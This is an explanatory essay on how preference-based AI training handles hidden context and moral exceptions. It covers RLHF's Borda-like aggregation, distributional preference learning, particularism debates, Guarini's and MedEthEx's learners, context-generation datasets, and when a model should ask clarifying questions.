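Real models can't give each option an arbitrary score either, because the same parameters determine all the scores. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this constraint can make simple scoring models rank an option above one that every annotator preferred to it, which the Borda count itself never does.

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, defend the standard method by pointing out that developers usually have only one person judge each pair. They prove that if one option beats every rival in such data, it gets the highest score. However, that option may not be the winner among the annotators. If a random annotator judges each pair in the phone example, A beats both rivals 36% of the time and B does so 40% of the time. In the remaining 24%, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so no option wins.

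When several judges compare each pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend training on the majority's choice. The model then ranks options by how many rivals they defeat (the Copeland rule), so A wins with two victories. As with majority verdicts, the drawback is that a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explores a different rule, which also chooses A here but draws at random among the leading options when majority preferences form a cycle.

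If the hidden context is who the annotators are, they also have a reason to lie. Suppose the annotators who favour A realise that B is its main competitor. They can claim to prefer C to B, which lowers B's score. If slightly more than a fifth of all annotators do this, A wins. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes a training method, Median-of-MLEs, that approximately removes the incentive to lie.

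### Is B the wrong answer?

B's victory has some merit, since nobody ranks B last, while 40% of annotators rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count tends to favour widely acceptable options over divisive ones. If the call might be about an emergency, most of us would probably advise a quick text.

Yet the model recommends the text without having weighed the emergency, because comparisons record which option people preferred but not by how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with nearly the same proportions as the phone call, in which the option corresponding to A is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and nothing in the rest. Its average value is 6, compared with 2.8 for B and 2 for C, but training still ranks B first. If A were instead disastrous in an emergency, B would be clearly better, and the comparisons could be the same.

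They also prove that no learning algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone. For instance, suppose two options each win half the time. The second may be 3 points better in half the contexts and 1 point worse in the rest, so it is better on average. Or it may be 1 point better in half and 3 points worse in the rest, so it is worse on average. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases.

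The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average value when hidden context acts like random noise that affects every option independently and to the same degree. A missing moral fact rarely acts like that. For example, an emergency weakens the case for ignoring the phone far more than it weakens the case for answering it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which saves most users a little time but may keep a few from going to college.

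Later work has tried to measure how much value such training loses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average value for users divided by the average value the method achieves. Halpern and colleagues report that the standard method's worst-case distortion grows at least in proportion to how sharply people's choices track their preferences. Even the best method's worst-case distortion grows at half that rate when it is limited to one anonymous comparison per person.

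*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* is more reassuring. It concludes that RLHF comes close to the best possible average across users if the compared replies are distributed like the model's own outputs before RLHF, and that otherwise the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This is a good reason not to expect typical systems to fail because their users differ. But a system with a high average can still serve a small group badly.

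### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy called distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of one number. They tested two versions. One outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option, and predicts that people will choose a over b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the gap between the means into a probability. The other version spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores. Both learn from ordinary comparisons, and nobody has to record the hidden context.

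The first version can fit the phone example almost perfectly. It does so if A has a mean of 2.6 and a standard deviation of 10, while B and C have means of 0.1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.02. The formula then predicts that A beats each rival about 60% of the time and that B nearly always beats C. A's large standard deviation marks it as the option whose merit depends on something missing from the text. A developer who ranks the options by their means would still choose A, but a cautious one who ranks them by the low end of each range would choose B.

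For a more realistic test, the researchers used a public dataset of conversations in which people had chosen the more helpful reply in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. When a model is trained on all the comparisons together, the training data doesn't show which criterion applied to each, so the criterion is hidden context. The researchers then gave each trained model 187 pairs of replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe reply and one harmful one. The cautious rule judged a reply by the score at the bottom 1% of its range of scores.

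| Training method | Data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with people on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and standard deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| The same, with the cautious rule | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, with the cautious rule | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

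In the best result, harmful choices fell from 47 pairs to 25, and agreement on helpfulness fell by only two percentage points. The improvement came from the cautious rule. Without it, both new versions chose harmful replies more often than the standard model did.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the method to detect that the data was mixed. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text explains. For the first version, it was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data, and 0.53 on the two combined. For the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. The drop on the combined data is informative for both versions, but a single value is hard to interpret, since 0.53 was the first version's result on the combined data and the ten-score version's result on the harmlessness data alone.

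The hidden context in this experiment was partly artificial. In the original dataset, the prompts revealed the criterion, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them only 63% of the time, about as often as the dataset's own researchers had.

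Caution works unusually well against jailbreaks because refusing is nearly always safe. In many moral dilemmas, every option is seriously wrong in some possible context, so a rule that avoids the worst case may not help much.

A wide range also doesn't reveal its cause. The annotators may have pictured different facts, held different values or answered carelessly, and Saravanan and colleagues' proof suggests that anonymous comparisons alone won't be enough to determine which. Knowing which answers came from the same person would help. In the phone example, everyone who prefers A to B also prefers A to C, so two answers from each annotator would reveal the two groups. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify such groups and their sizes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) investigates whether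 a model can infer a new person's scores from a few of their choices. Even so, the model can't tell from those choices whether the person put A first because they value the client's time or because they assumed the boss's call was routine.

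## Can examples alone teach when a moral consideration stops counting?

Even if a dataset states every relevant fact, a model still has to learn from the labels how each fact affects the verdict. This would be fairly easy if a fact always counted the same way, but a lie that would be wrong over dinner is part of the fun in a poker game. Philosophers disagree about whether principles govern such changes, and about whether anyone could learn them from cases alone.

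### Ross, Dancy and their critics

In 1930 the British philosopher W. D. Ross proposed that morality consists of several basic duties that can conflict. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) lists seven: keeping promises, making amends, returning favours, treating people as they deserve, doing good, avoiding harm and improving oneself. Ross called them prima facie duties, but later apologised for the phrase, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. It means "at first sight", which suggests a duty that may turn out not to exist, whereas Ross meant a consideration that always counts, though others can outweigh it. If you stop to help the victim of a car accident and so miss a lunch you had promised to attend, the promise still counts against what you did. Ross gave no formula for weighing one duty against another.

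Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, holds that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. This view is called holism about reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains the vocabulary with the example of a funny remark. The humour is normally a reason to make the remark, but only if the audience will appreciate it, so a receptive audience is an enabler. If the remark would also be offensive, the offence may be a disabler, and then the humour is no reason at all. Ross would have said that the humour is still a reason, but that the offence outweighs it. If everyone in the room is unduly gloomy, the humour counts for more, so the gloom is an intensifier.

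Nate Jackson (2016), in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*, recounts two of Dancy's examples. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it, but not once you learn that the lender stole it. And when someone takes a pin out of his daughter's heel, Dancy holds that the pain this causes doesn't count against doing it. The pin example is less convincing than the book example, which works well, because a painless method would have been better, and this suggests that the pain did count against removing the pin.

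Particularists conclude that no set of principles captures morality. Generalists reply that this doesn't follow from holism, because the exceptions may themselves follow rules. Kant, for instance, arguably held the principle that happiness counts in favour of an act only when the moral law permits both the happiness and the way of getting it. Under this principle, happiness is a reason in some cases and not in others. Dancy answers that if holism is true, any principle without exceptions would be a "cosmic accident".

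Some generalists deny that the underlying reasons change at all. They say lying is wrong only when it is dishonest, and a poker player who bluffs isn't being dishonest. Particularists respond that the moral weight of honesty also depends on context, since a spy can be too honest. Other philosophers propose defeasible norms, which allow exceptions. Richard Holton suggests that lying is wrong unless another principle supersedes that one, while Mark Lance and Margaret Little suggest that it is wrong in normal conditions. Norms of this kind are probably closest to how most people talk, but they don't help a learner much, because someone who doesn't already know that poker is an exception can't learn it from "lying is normally wrong".

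### Lying in a game of bluff

In the poker example, let L be 1 if the speaker lies and 0 if they tell the truth, and let G be 1 in a game of bluff and 0 in ordinary conversation.

| | Ordinary talk (G = 0) | Game of bluff (G = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Truth (L = 0) | acceptable | wrong |
| Lie (L = 1) | wrong | acceptable |

"Wrong" is a strong word for truthfully announcing your cards, but it does spoil the game for everyone else.

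The simplest model gives each feature a fixed weight and answers "wrong" when the total is above zero:

score = w_L·L + w_G·G + b

The four cells then require the following:

- truth in ordinary talk: b < 0
- lie in ordinary talk: w_L + b > 0
- truth in the game: w_G + b > 0
- lie in the game: w_L + w_G + b < 0

Adding the second and third lines gives w_L + w_G + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w_L + w_G + 2b < 0, so no weights can satisfy both. If we train such a model with the cross-entropy loss on equal numbers of all four cases, it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.5 in every case.

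A network with a hidden layer, meaning a row of units between the input and the output, can do better. One hidden unit switches on when L − G is above 0.5, which happens only for a lie in ordinary talk. Another switches on when G − L is above 0.5, which happens only for a truth in the game. The output is "wrong" if either unit is on. A formula with one extra term does the same job:

score = L + G − 2LG − 0.5

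The weight on lying in this formula is effectively 1 − 2G, so it is +1 in ordinary talk and −1 in the game. Lying therefore behaves as a holist would expect, but a one-line rule still covers every case, which supports the generalists' claim that holism leaves room for principles. A philosopher who thinks that reasons never change could also replace both features with one, "breaking the conventions of the conversation", and give it a fixed weight. The two hidden units together compute that feature.

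Now suppose the training data has no lies told in games. Replace the 2 in the formula with an unknown number c:

score = L + G − cLG − 0.5

In the three remaining cells, L or G is zero, so c has no effect on the score. If c is 0, the model gives the bluff a score of 1.5 and calls it wrong. If c is 2, the model gives it −0.5 and calls it acceptable. Both versions have the same loss on every training example, and adding more examples of the same three kinds wouldn't separate them. Gradient descent would leave c wherever it started. A real network's answer would depend on its random starting weights and other details of training. By contrast, if the fixed-weight model fits the three cells, it has to call the bluff wrong.

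A fine-tuned language model might well judge the bluff correctly because its pretraining text included a good deal about poker. In that case it learned the exception from that text, since the labels contain no information about it.

### The argument from patterns

Two yes/no features give four combinations, but twenty give 1,048,576. If the verdict for each combination were independent of all the others, we could learn nothing about the last 48,576 from labels for the first million. People meet far fewer cases than that and still judge new ones, so they must be relying on something that the cases share.

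Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, turn this thought against the particularists. They start from an everyday sequence. We hear that someone broke a promise and think it wrong. We learn that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and change our minds. Then we learn that many more people died as a result, and change them back. At each step a plain fact changes the verdict. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

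1. Two situations that are alike in every non-moral respect are morally alike.
2. So a complete non-moral description settles whether an act is right, and the word "right" applies to a possibly endless list of such descriptions.
3. People learn "right" from a limited number of cases and then apply it competently to new ones.
4. They could do this only if the descriptions on the list have something in common that a finite creature can pick up.
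5. A statement that connects this common pattern with rightness is a moral principle.

The pattern doesn't have to be simple. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, illustrates this with Wittgenstein's example of games. Suppose one game shares a feature with a second, the second shares a different feature with a third, and the third shares yet another with a fourth. No single feature belongs to all four, but each game has at least one of the three, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count that as something in common. Tsu also reports Jay Garfield's objection that a pattern people can learn would have to be fairly short and clear, yet nobody has managed to state one even for games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people often follow patterns they can't put into words.

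Results from machine learning support them on that point. Delphi can't output a rule that separates bad conduct from the rest, but its parameters amount to a finite formula that maps descriptions to verdicts, and the formula works well on cases outside its training examples. If the researchers had assigned two labels by coin toss, any network would have scored about 50% on new cases, so success on new cases requires some pattern in the labels.

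The problem is the last step. Particularists accept that some enormous function connects the facts of a situation with the right verdict, but they deny that it is a principle if it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. Delphi's 11 billion parameters are a fair example of such a function. The pattern is also in annotators' judgements, which could follow a pattern even if rightness itself did not. Since neither people nor models get every case right, the pattern may hold only roughly, and only for familiar kinds of cases.

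McNaughton and Rawling, in *Naturalism and Normativity*, add that a pattern may be visible only to someone with suitable concepts. Tin openers come in many forms, and a purely physical description gives no reason to group them together because it leaves out their purpose. Anyone who knows what tins are for can group them easily. Moral reasons might similarly have no pattern in purely descriptive terms. If so, this is less of a problem for language models than for a machine that had only physical measurements, since language models learn from text full of descriptions of purposes, insults and betrayals.

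### Dancy's reply

Dancy (1999), in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?*, agrees that we might acquire moral concepts from instances, but denies that the instances must be similar in a way that only a generalist can accept. One of his models is Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, on which people learn what birds are by picking up typical features, such as wings, feathers and flight. A penguin can't fly, but it counts as a bird because it has enough of the other features. We might recognise right acts in the same way. His other model is the neural network, which learns to classify without anyone giving it a rule. Paul Churchland's *Rules* makes a related point about animals. Wolves and chimpanzees maintain a complex social order, and their young learn to respect it, although they have no language in which to state a rule.

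This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a learner must hold a principle in mind and apply it, since the two hidden units in the poker example contain no sentence about lying. It is a weaker reply to the pattern argument. We can still read a rule off those units, and the network could learn that rule only because the labels followed one.

Prototypes also have difficulty with exceptions. A bluff has most of the features of a typical lie: the speaker says something false, means others to believe it, and takes their money when they do. A learner that counted shared features would classify bluffs as lies. To classify them correctly, it would have to know that being part of a game outweighs those features, which is what it was supposed to learn from the examples.

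Groff and Symons (2023), in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, would reject Dancy's appeal to networks for the opposite reason. They argue that an artificial system can't have practical wisdom as Aristotle describes it, because such wisdom neither follows rules nor generalises. Machine learning does generalise from its training data, but few people's everyday judgement would meet Groff and Symons's definition of practical wisdom. It is also hard to see what experience could contribute to wisdom that never generalised from it.

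### Guarini's Moral Case Classifier

The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion by building networks. His *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010) uses them to question whether such networks support particularism, and Guarini (2013) examines the inner workings of one network in detail.

The Moral Case Classifier has only 57 artificial neurons: eight input units, 24 hidden units, 24 context units and one output unit. In every case, Jack or Jill kills the other or allows the other to die, and the description can include any of six motives and eight consequences. The network receives the case one phrase at a time. After each phrase, the context units copy the hidden units' values and feed them back in with the next phrase, which gives the network a short-term memory. The target output is 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one. Guarini trained the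 network on 59 cases and tested it on 267.

He tried two ways of training. In the simpler one, the target stays at zero until the network has received the whole case. In the other, which he calls subcase training, the network also has to classify the case as it comes in. Some networks couldn't learn the task without subcase training, and those that could learned faster with it. This may be because a target that changes after a phrase shows what that phrase did, while a single label on the finished case leaves the network to work out which of several phrases was responsible. The broken promise that saved a life and then led to many deaths is an example of a case where the target would change as phrases are added.

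Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which you wake up attached to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini trained the network to classify allowing someone to die as permissible when it frees you from a burden forced on you, but to classify killing for the same reason as impermissible. After training on four cases of each sort, the network gave the expected answer on all 33 test cases of each sort, though these recombined phrases it had been trained on.

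Guarini tested whether the network treats "killing to escape a burden" as one indivisible whole or weighs the killing against the escape from a burden. He presented the parts separately. The network classified a killing with no further details, which had never been a training case, as impermissible. When he replaced the verb with a meaningless placeholder and kept the freedom from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible. The two features therefore seem to have opposite effects, and killing outweighs freedom from a burden when both are present.

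The hidden units support this reading. Their 24 values place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocents move a case towards the impermissible end of the direction in which the points vary most, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering move it towards the permissible end. One case of killing to escape a burden was closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, by a measure of distance that allows for how widely each group is spread, but the network's final output was still "impermissible". In Guarini's explanation, killing counts against an act and freedom from a burden counts in its favour at both stages of the network, but their relative strength changes between the stages.

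Guarini concludes that contributory standards describe the network better than thorough holism does. Under such a standard, a feature always counts in the same direction, subject to a list of enablers and disablers short enough to use in reasoning. Unlike a fixed weight, the feature's strength can vary with circumstances in ways nobody could list. For instance, planning a killing in advance makes a bank robber's act worse, while careful planning in a just war may make the killing less bad by keeping it under control.

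Guarini's evidence counts most strongly against the extreme view that each combination of features works as an indivisible whole. A learner that worked this way would need a separate entry for every case and couldn't generalise. Dancy's view is more moderate, since he allows features a default direction that the context can reverse. Guarini's main argument against this view is a thought experiment that doesn't depend on the network. He imagines a large man stuck in the only exit of a cave. In one version, the people inside can save themselves only by killing him. In another, wounding him badly is enough, and in the last, they only need to ask him to make an effort. The killing seems morally closer to the wounding than to the request, which would be odd if saving many lives had reduced the killing's moral weight to zero.

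This is persuasive about killing but doesn't apply to poker, where a bluff seems no worse than any other move. The network's results can't settle the wider question either, because Guarini chose the labels. Training doesn't require a network to reverse any feature if it can fit the labels without doing so. The network would have to treat lying in opposite ways in the two settings if it were trained on all four cells of the poker table. Guarini accepts that more complex systems may not work like his.

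### MedEthEx, a principle learned from four cases

Anderson and colleagues wanted a learner that produces a principle people can read. Their program MedEthEx, an early program related to the Andersons' system described earlier, handles a single dilemma in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. The program receives numbers, rather than a description in words, for how far each option satisfies or violates three duties. They trained it on four cases. For each duty, the table gives the correct option's number minus the other option's, so a positive figure means that the duty favours the correct option.

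| The patient refuses | Correct option | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a life-saving antibiotic, on long-held religious grounds | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| a medicine that would only ease symptoms, because of false rumours | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| chemotherapy that would add a few months, in the belief that he has no cancer | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
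| simple surgery on a facial growth, apparently out of depression | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The researchers say that fixed weights aren't expressive enough for such duties, and their own cases show it. If h, g and a are the weights for harm, good and autonomy, the antibiotic case requires 3a > 4(h + g) and the chemotherapy case requires h + g > a. Together these imply 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

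MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a method that searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The negative examples here were the same four cases with the two options swapped. The program found that one option is better than another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- autonomy favours it by 3 or more
- harm counts against it by no more than 1, good by no more than 3, and autonomy by no more than 1
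- harm favours it by 1 or more, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2
- good favours it by 3 or more, and autonomy counts against it by no more than 2

Under the rule, a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The rule gave the intended answer in the other 14 possible cases of the dilemma. A doctor can read the rule and object to it, which nobody can do with Guarini's 24 dimensions.

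However, MedEthEx learns to settle conflicts between duties only after someone has decided which duties a case involves and how far each option violates them. That person therefore also decides when a duty stops counting. If a similar program had a duty of honesty, the person entering a poker bluff would first have to decide whether bluffing violates it. If they entered zero, for no violation, they would already have made the judgement that the examples were meant to teach.

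Like any learner, the program also has to extrapolate to cases outside its training data. The second condition covers options that do worse on all three duties than the training case that produced it. Anderson and colleagues call this somewhat speculative and say the program will revise the condition if a counterexample turns up.

### Which examples to collect

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, two generalists, argue that people can acquire moral skill only if a limited number of considerations matter and a limited number of enablers and disablers affect them. Such limits would leave a model far fewer numbers to estimate. With the twenty features, a formula in which every combination could matter has 1,048,576 numbers, while one in which features interact only in pairs, as lying and the game do, has 211 (one constant, 20 weights and 190 terms for pairs). Anyone who trains a model on a few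 thousand cases is assuming that morality has something like these limits, though particularists may doubt it.

To learn that two features interact, a model needs examples that contain both. A random sample of everyday conduct will include plenty of lies and some games, but few lies told in games, so researchers have to seek out such cases. Some have begun to build datasets of exceptions.

They should also be careful not to infer moral importance from how often an exception occurs. Väyrynen (2004) argues in *Particularism and Default Reasons* that the share of cases in which something undermines a reason depends on how the world happens to be, and not on the reason itself. In a town full of card players, most lies might be bluffs, but that wouldn't make it any more acceptable to lie to your doctor.

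Guarini's results with partial cases suggest that it would help to label the same case before and after adding a fact. Some added facts, such as the colour of the tablecloth, should make no moral difference. Otherwise, a model might learn that any extra detail excuses an action.

A label can't show whether a consideration has stopped counting or has been outweighed. A lie that saves a life and a bluff at poker are both labelled "acceptable". If we add a truthful option that would work just as well, the life-saving lie becomes wrong, because nothing outweighs the lying any more, but the bluff is still fine. Pairs of cases with and without the truthful option would teach a model this difference, which more examples of acceptable lies would not.

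Researchers need to choose the test set just as carefully. If they split their examples at random, bluffs will probably land in both the training and test sets, and a high score may mean only that the model has seen that exception before. A harder test, also useful for current models, is to keep every example of a chosen combination out of training, though researchers can only withhold combinations they have thought of.

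## How can the missing context be supplied?

When a description such as "ignoring a phone call from my boss" is too short to judge, the missing context can be added. Most of the methods below differ in whether that context comes from a crowd worker, a language model, a camera or the person asking.

### Writing longer examples

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) contains 12,000 seven-sentence stories written by crowd workers. Each story gives a norm, a situation, a character's intention, and two actions that would fulfil that intention, with a likely consequence for each. One action follows the norm and the other breaks it. In one story, people are expected to keep their pets on a leash, and James wants to tire out his border collie. He can walk her on the leash for an hour, or he can let her run loose, and she jumps on a pedestrian who threatens to call animal control.

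The researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, one of the models tested on ETHICS, to classify single actions as moral or immoral, and gave it more of the story each time. One of their three test sets had unfamiliar norms, another left out the words that most often revealed the label, and the third had pairs of actions with very similar wording.

| Input | Unfamiliar norms | No giveaway words | Similar wording |
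|---|---|---|---|
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| The same, with situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| The same, with the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

More context helped, but the biggest gain before the last row came from adding the norm, which is more or less the rule the model should apply. The 99% is misleading because workers tended to give good actions happy endings and bad actions unhappy ones, and the model scored 98–99% from the consequences alone. Someone asking for advice also doesn't yet know the consequences, such as whether the dog will jump on anybody.

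The two actions in a story share one situation, so the model learns to tell better conduct from worse within a setting. The stories weren't designed to show the same action with opposite labels in two settings, and a model would need such examples to learn when bluffing is acceptable.

### Generating facts that change the verdict

Defeasible norms give way when someone adds certain facts, and Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, built a large dataset of such facts. Setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. They produced the data as follows:

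1. GPT-3 wrote 212,000 contexts for 60,000 everyday actions from Social Chemistry. Some made the action more acceptable and others less, and each came with a reason.
2. A second model, called the critic, had learned from human ratings which contexts were plausible. It kept 85,000 examples.
3. The researchers trained a much smaller model on these examples and had it write new contexts.
4. The critic filtered the new contexts, and another program removed those that repeated each other. The researchers retrained the small model on what was left, then repeated the cycle.

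The finished dataset has 115,000 actions and 578,000 contexts. Human raters accepted 85.9% of a sample, so roughly 80,000 of the contexts are probably faulty. Some errors are harmless, such as treating being in a relationship as relevant to whether someone may stay up all night. Others are debatable. When the researchers prompted the model for a fact that would make offering people money less acceptable, it generated one about the recipient being financially vulnerable. Rao and colleagues count this as an error because need makes generosity better, but need can also make an offer exploitative.

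The critic rated 86% of the final small model's contexts as valid, compared with 77% of GPT-4's and 53% of GPT-3's. However, the critic had also selected the small model's training data. Human raters accepted only 71% of the small model's contexts and 56% of GPT-3's, so the critic overrated the small model. The small model still beat GPT-3, but the comparison with GPT-4 is doubtful because no human raters checked it.

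The labels record only whether a fact counts for or against an action. A model can learn from them that dry grass counts against lighting a campfire, but not whether dry grass makes lighting one wrong.

### Asking the user

A user usually knows whether there was a meeting, so a model could ask. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022), in *ClarifyDelphi*, trained a model to ask the question whose answer would most change Delphi's verdict. If someone offers a cup of coffee, "Who did you offer it to?" is a more useful question than "When did you offer it?", because the answer might be a colleague or a toddler.

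They began with 6,425 situations and had five crowd workers write a question about each. A language model learned to write similar questions, and a second model learned to invent two answers to each question, one supporting the usual verdict (s) and one weakening it (w). A third model merged each answer with the original situation so that Delphi could judge the result. The reward for a question was

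r = JSD(P_w ‖ P_s)

where P_w and P_s are Delphi's probabilities for "bad", "okay" and "good" after each answer. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2

With natural logarithms, the reward runs from 0 for identical probabilities to about 0.69 for probabilities that don't overlap. Suppose Delphi gives "bad", "okay" and "good" probabilities of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70 for the colleague and 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 for the toddler. The reward for asking "Who?" is 0.46. If the answers to "When?" only move the first set to 0.06, 0.29 and 0.65, the reward for that question is about 0.001. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the question writer towards questions with higher rewards.

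The researchers tested the result on 500 new situations. For each question, human raters tried to think of one answer that would support their own verdict and another that would undermine it. The middle column gives the share of questions for which they could think of both.

| Method | Raters could imagine both answers | Invented answers that reversed Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ClarifyDelphi | 44% | 25% |
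| Always asking "why" | 37% | 22% |
| Writing many questions and choosing the one with the highest divergence | 35% | 33% |
| The question writer without reinforcement learning | 34% | 21% |

People judged ClarifyDelphi's questions the best, though always asking "why" did nearly as well. Selecting directly for divergence (third row) changed Delphi's verdict most often, yet people found those questions little better than the untrained writer's, which suggests that divergence is an imperfect reward. Some of those questions probably scored high on divergence because of quirks in Delphi's probabilities, which Pyatkin and colleagues admit are not always reliable.

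### Showing the scene

We often see the deciding fact without anyone describing it. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models can use such facts, using the NormLens dataset. To build it, the researchers had ChatGPT read a photograph's caption, name an action that would be fine in that scene, and describe another scene where the same action would be wrong. They then searched 1.4 million captions for a photograph that fitted the second scene. Five annotators judged each of about 2,200 pairs of image and action as wrong, okay or impossible, and explained why.

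The annotators all agreed on 934 cases, split between two answers on 1,049, and used all three answers on the remaining 230 or so. Every action from ChatGPT was supposed to be wrong, but the annotators unanimously called only 187 wrong, compared with 350 okay and 397 impossible. Some of the photographs probably didn't match the scenes the actions were meant for. Even so, a language model's intended labels need to be checked before they are used.

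On the unanimous cases, GPT-4 scored 43.2% when given only the action and 74.7% when also given a caption written by a separate image model. Models of that time that took in the image directly scored only 34–42%, where guessing would score 33%.

Models have become much better at describing images since then, but *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) still reports weaknesses. Its dataset pairs each of 8,444 images with several actions, 21,977 in all. Three annotators rated each action from 1 to 5 and noted whether they had based their rating on the text, the image or both. The image mattered in 82% of cases. For example, accepting an opened bottle of water from a stranger sounds risky, but the annotators were fairly relaxed about it when the picture showed an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place.

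Park and colleagues then took pairs of actions for the same image whose average human ratings were at least a point apart. The models ranked 53–62% of these pairs correctly, not much better than chance. Removing the image rarely changed a model's rating, even when its explanation had relied on the image. Supplying a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will use it.

Benchmarks have also begun to use video. *NoRA* (2026) describes EgoNormia, in which models choose and justify actions in videos filmed from a participant's point of view. Video of a scene still can't show what happened before it, such as a promise made last week or the theft of the book someone is holding.

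### When is a question worth asking?

ClarifyDelphi's reward depends on how much the answer to a question would change the verdict, but not on how likely that answer is. Almost any verdict has some rare exception, so a model that asked about every possible exception would never give a verdict.

Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, use a measure that includes likelihood. The expected regret of acting now is

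expected regret = Σ_g P(g) × [best payoff in g − payoff of the chosen action in g]

where g is a possible state of affairs, and the chosen action is the one that looks best without further information. In their model, people become more likely to ask as this number rises.

In the phone call example, there is a 40% chance that the employee is in a meeting. For simplicity, we assume that "acceptable" is the right verdict in a meeting and "wrong" is right otherwise. If a mistaken verdict loses the user 10 points, answering "wrong" has an expected regret of 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, so it is worth asking a question that loses the user 1 point.

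Suppose that one in a thousand people who say "I broke into a building" was rescuing somebody, and that wrongly judging a rescuer carries a regret of 10 points. The expected regret of answering "wrong" is 0.001 × 10 = 0.01, so a chatbot should answer without asking. The speaker's failure to mention a fire is also evidence against a rescue, since most people who had run into a burning building would mention it. But if the model controls the building's doors and could trap a firefighter inside, the regret might be 5,000 points. The expected regret would then be 5, and the model should check.

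Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran two experiments on how people decide. In one, 125 participants answered requests, such as a customer asking a bartender what drinks there were. When participants didn't know the customer's taste, they tended to list all the drinks if there were four, and to ask more often if there were eight. Listing the possibilities also works for the phone call, where "Fine if you were in a meeting, otherwise you should have picked up" covers both cases without a question.

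In the other experiment, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated how likely they were to ask which one. Across scenarios of this kind, the rating rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there were two possibilities instead of one, and didn't rise further with three. Serious consequences, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, added only about 4.5 points. People seem to respond much more to being unsure than to how serious a mistake would be, and a model trained to copy their questions might do the same.

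*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, an assistant that calculates whether to ask the user a question before acting. REVOIR lists what the user might want, simulates the user's answer, and estimates how much that answer would improve its action. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking and answering.

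One test of REVOIR used cooking tasks for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With a few example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also beat a method that always asked by about 6 percentage points. Ordinary reasoning models didn't acquire this skill by thinking for longer. In a separate test on ambiguous factual questions, they generally asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

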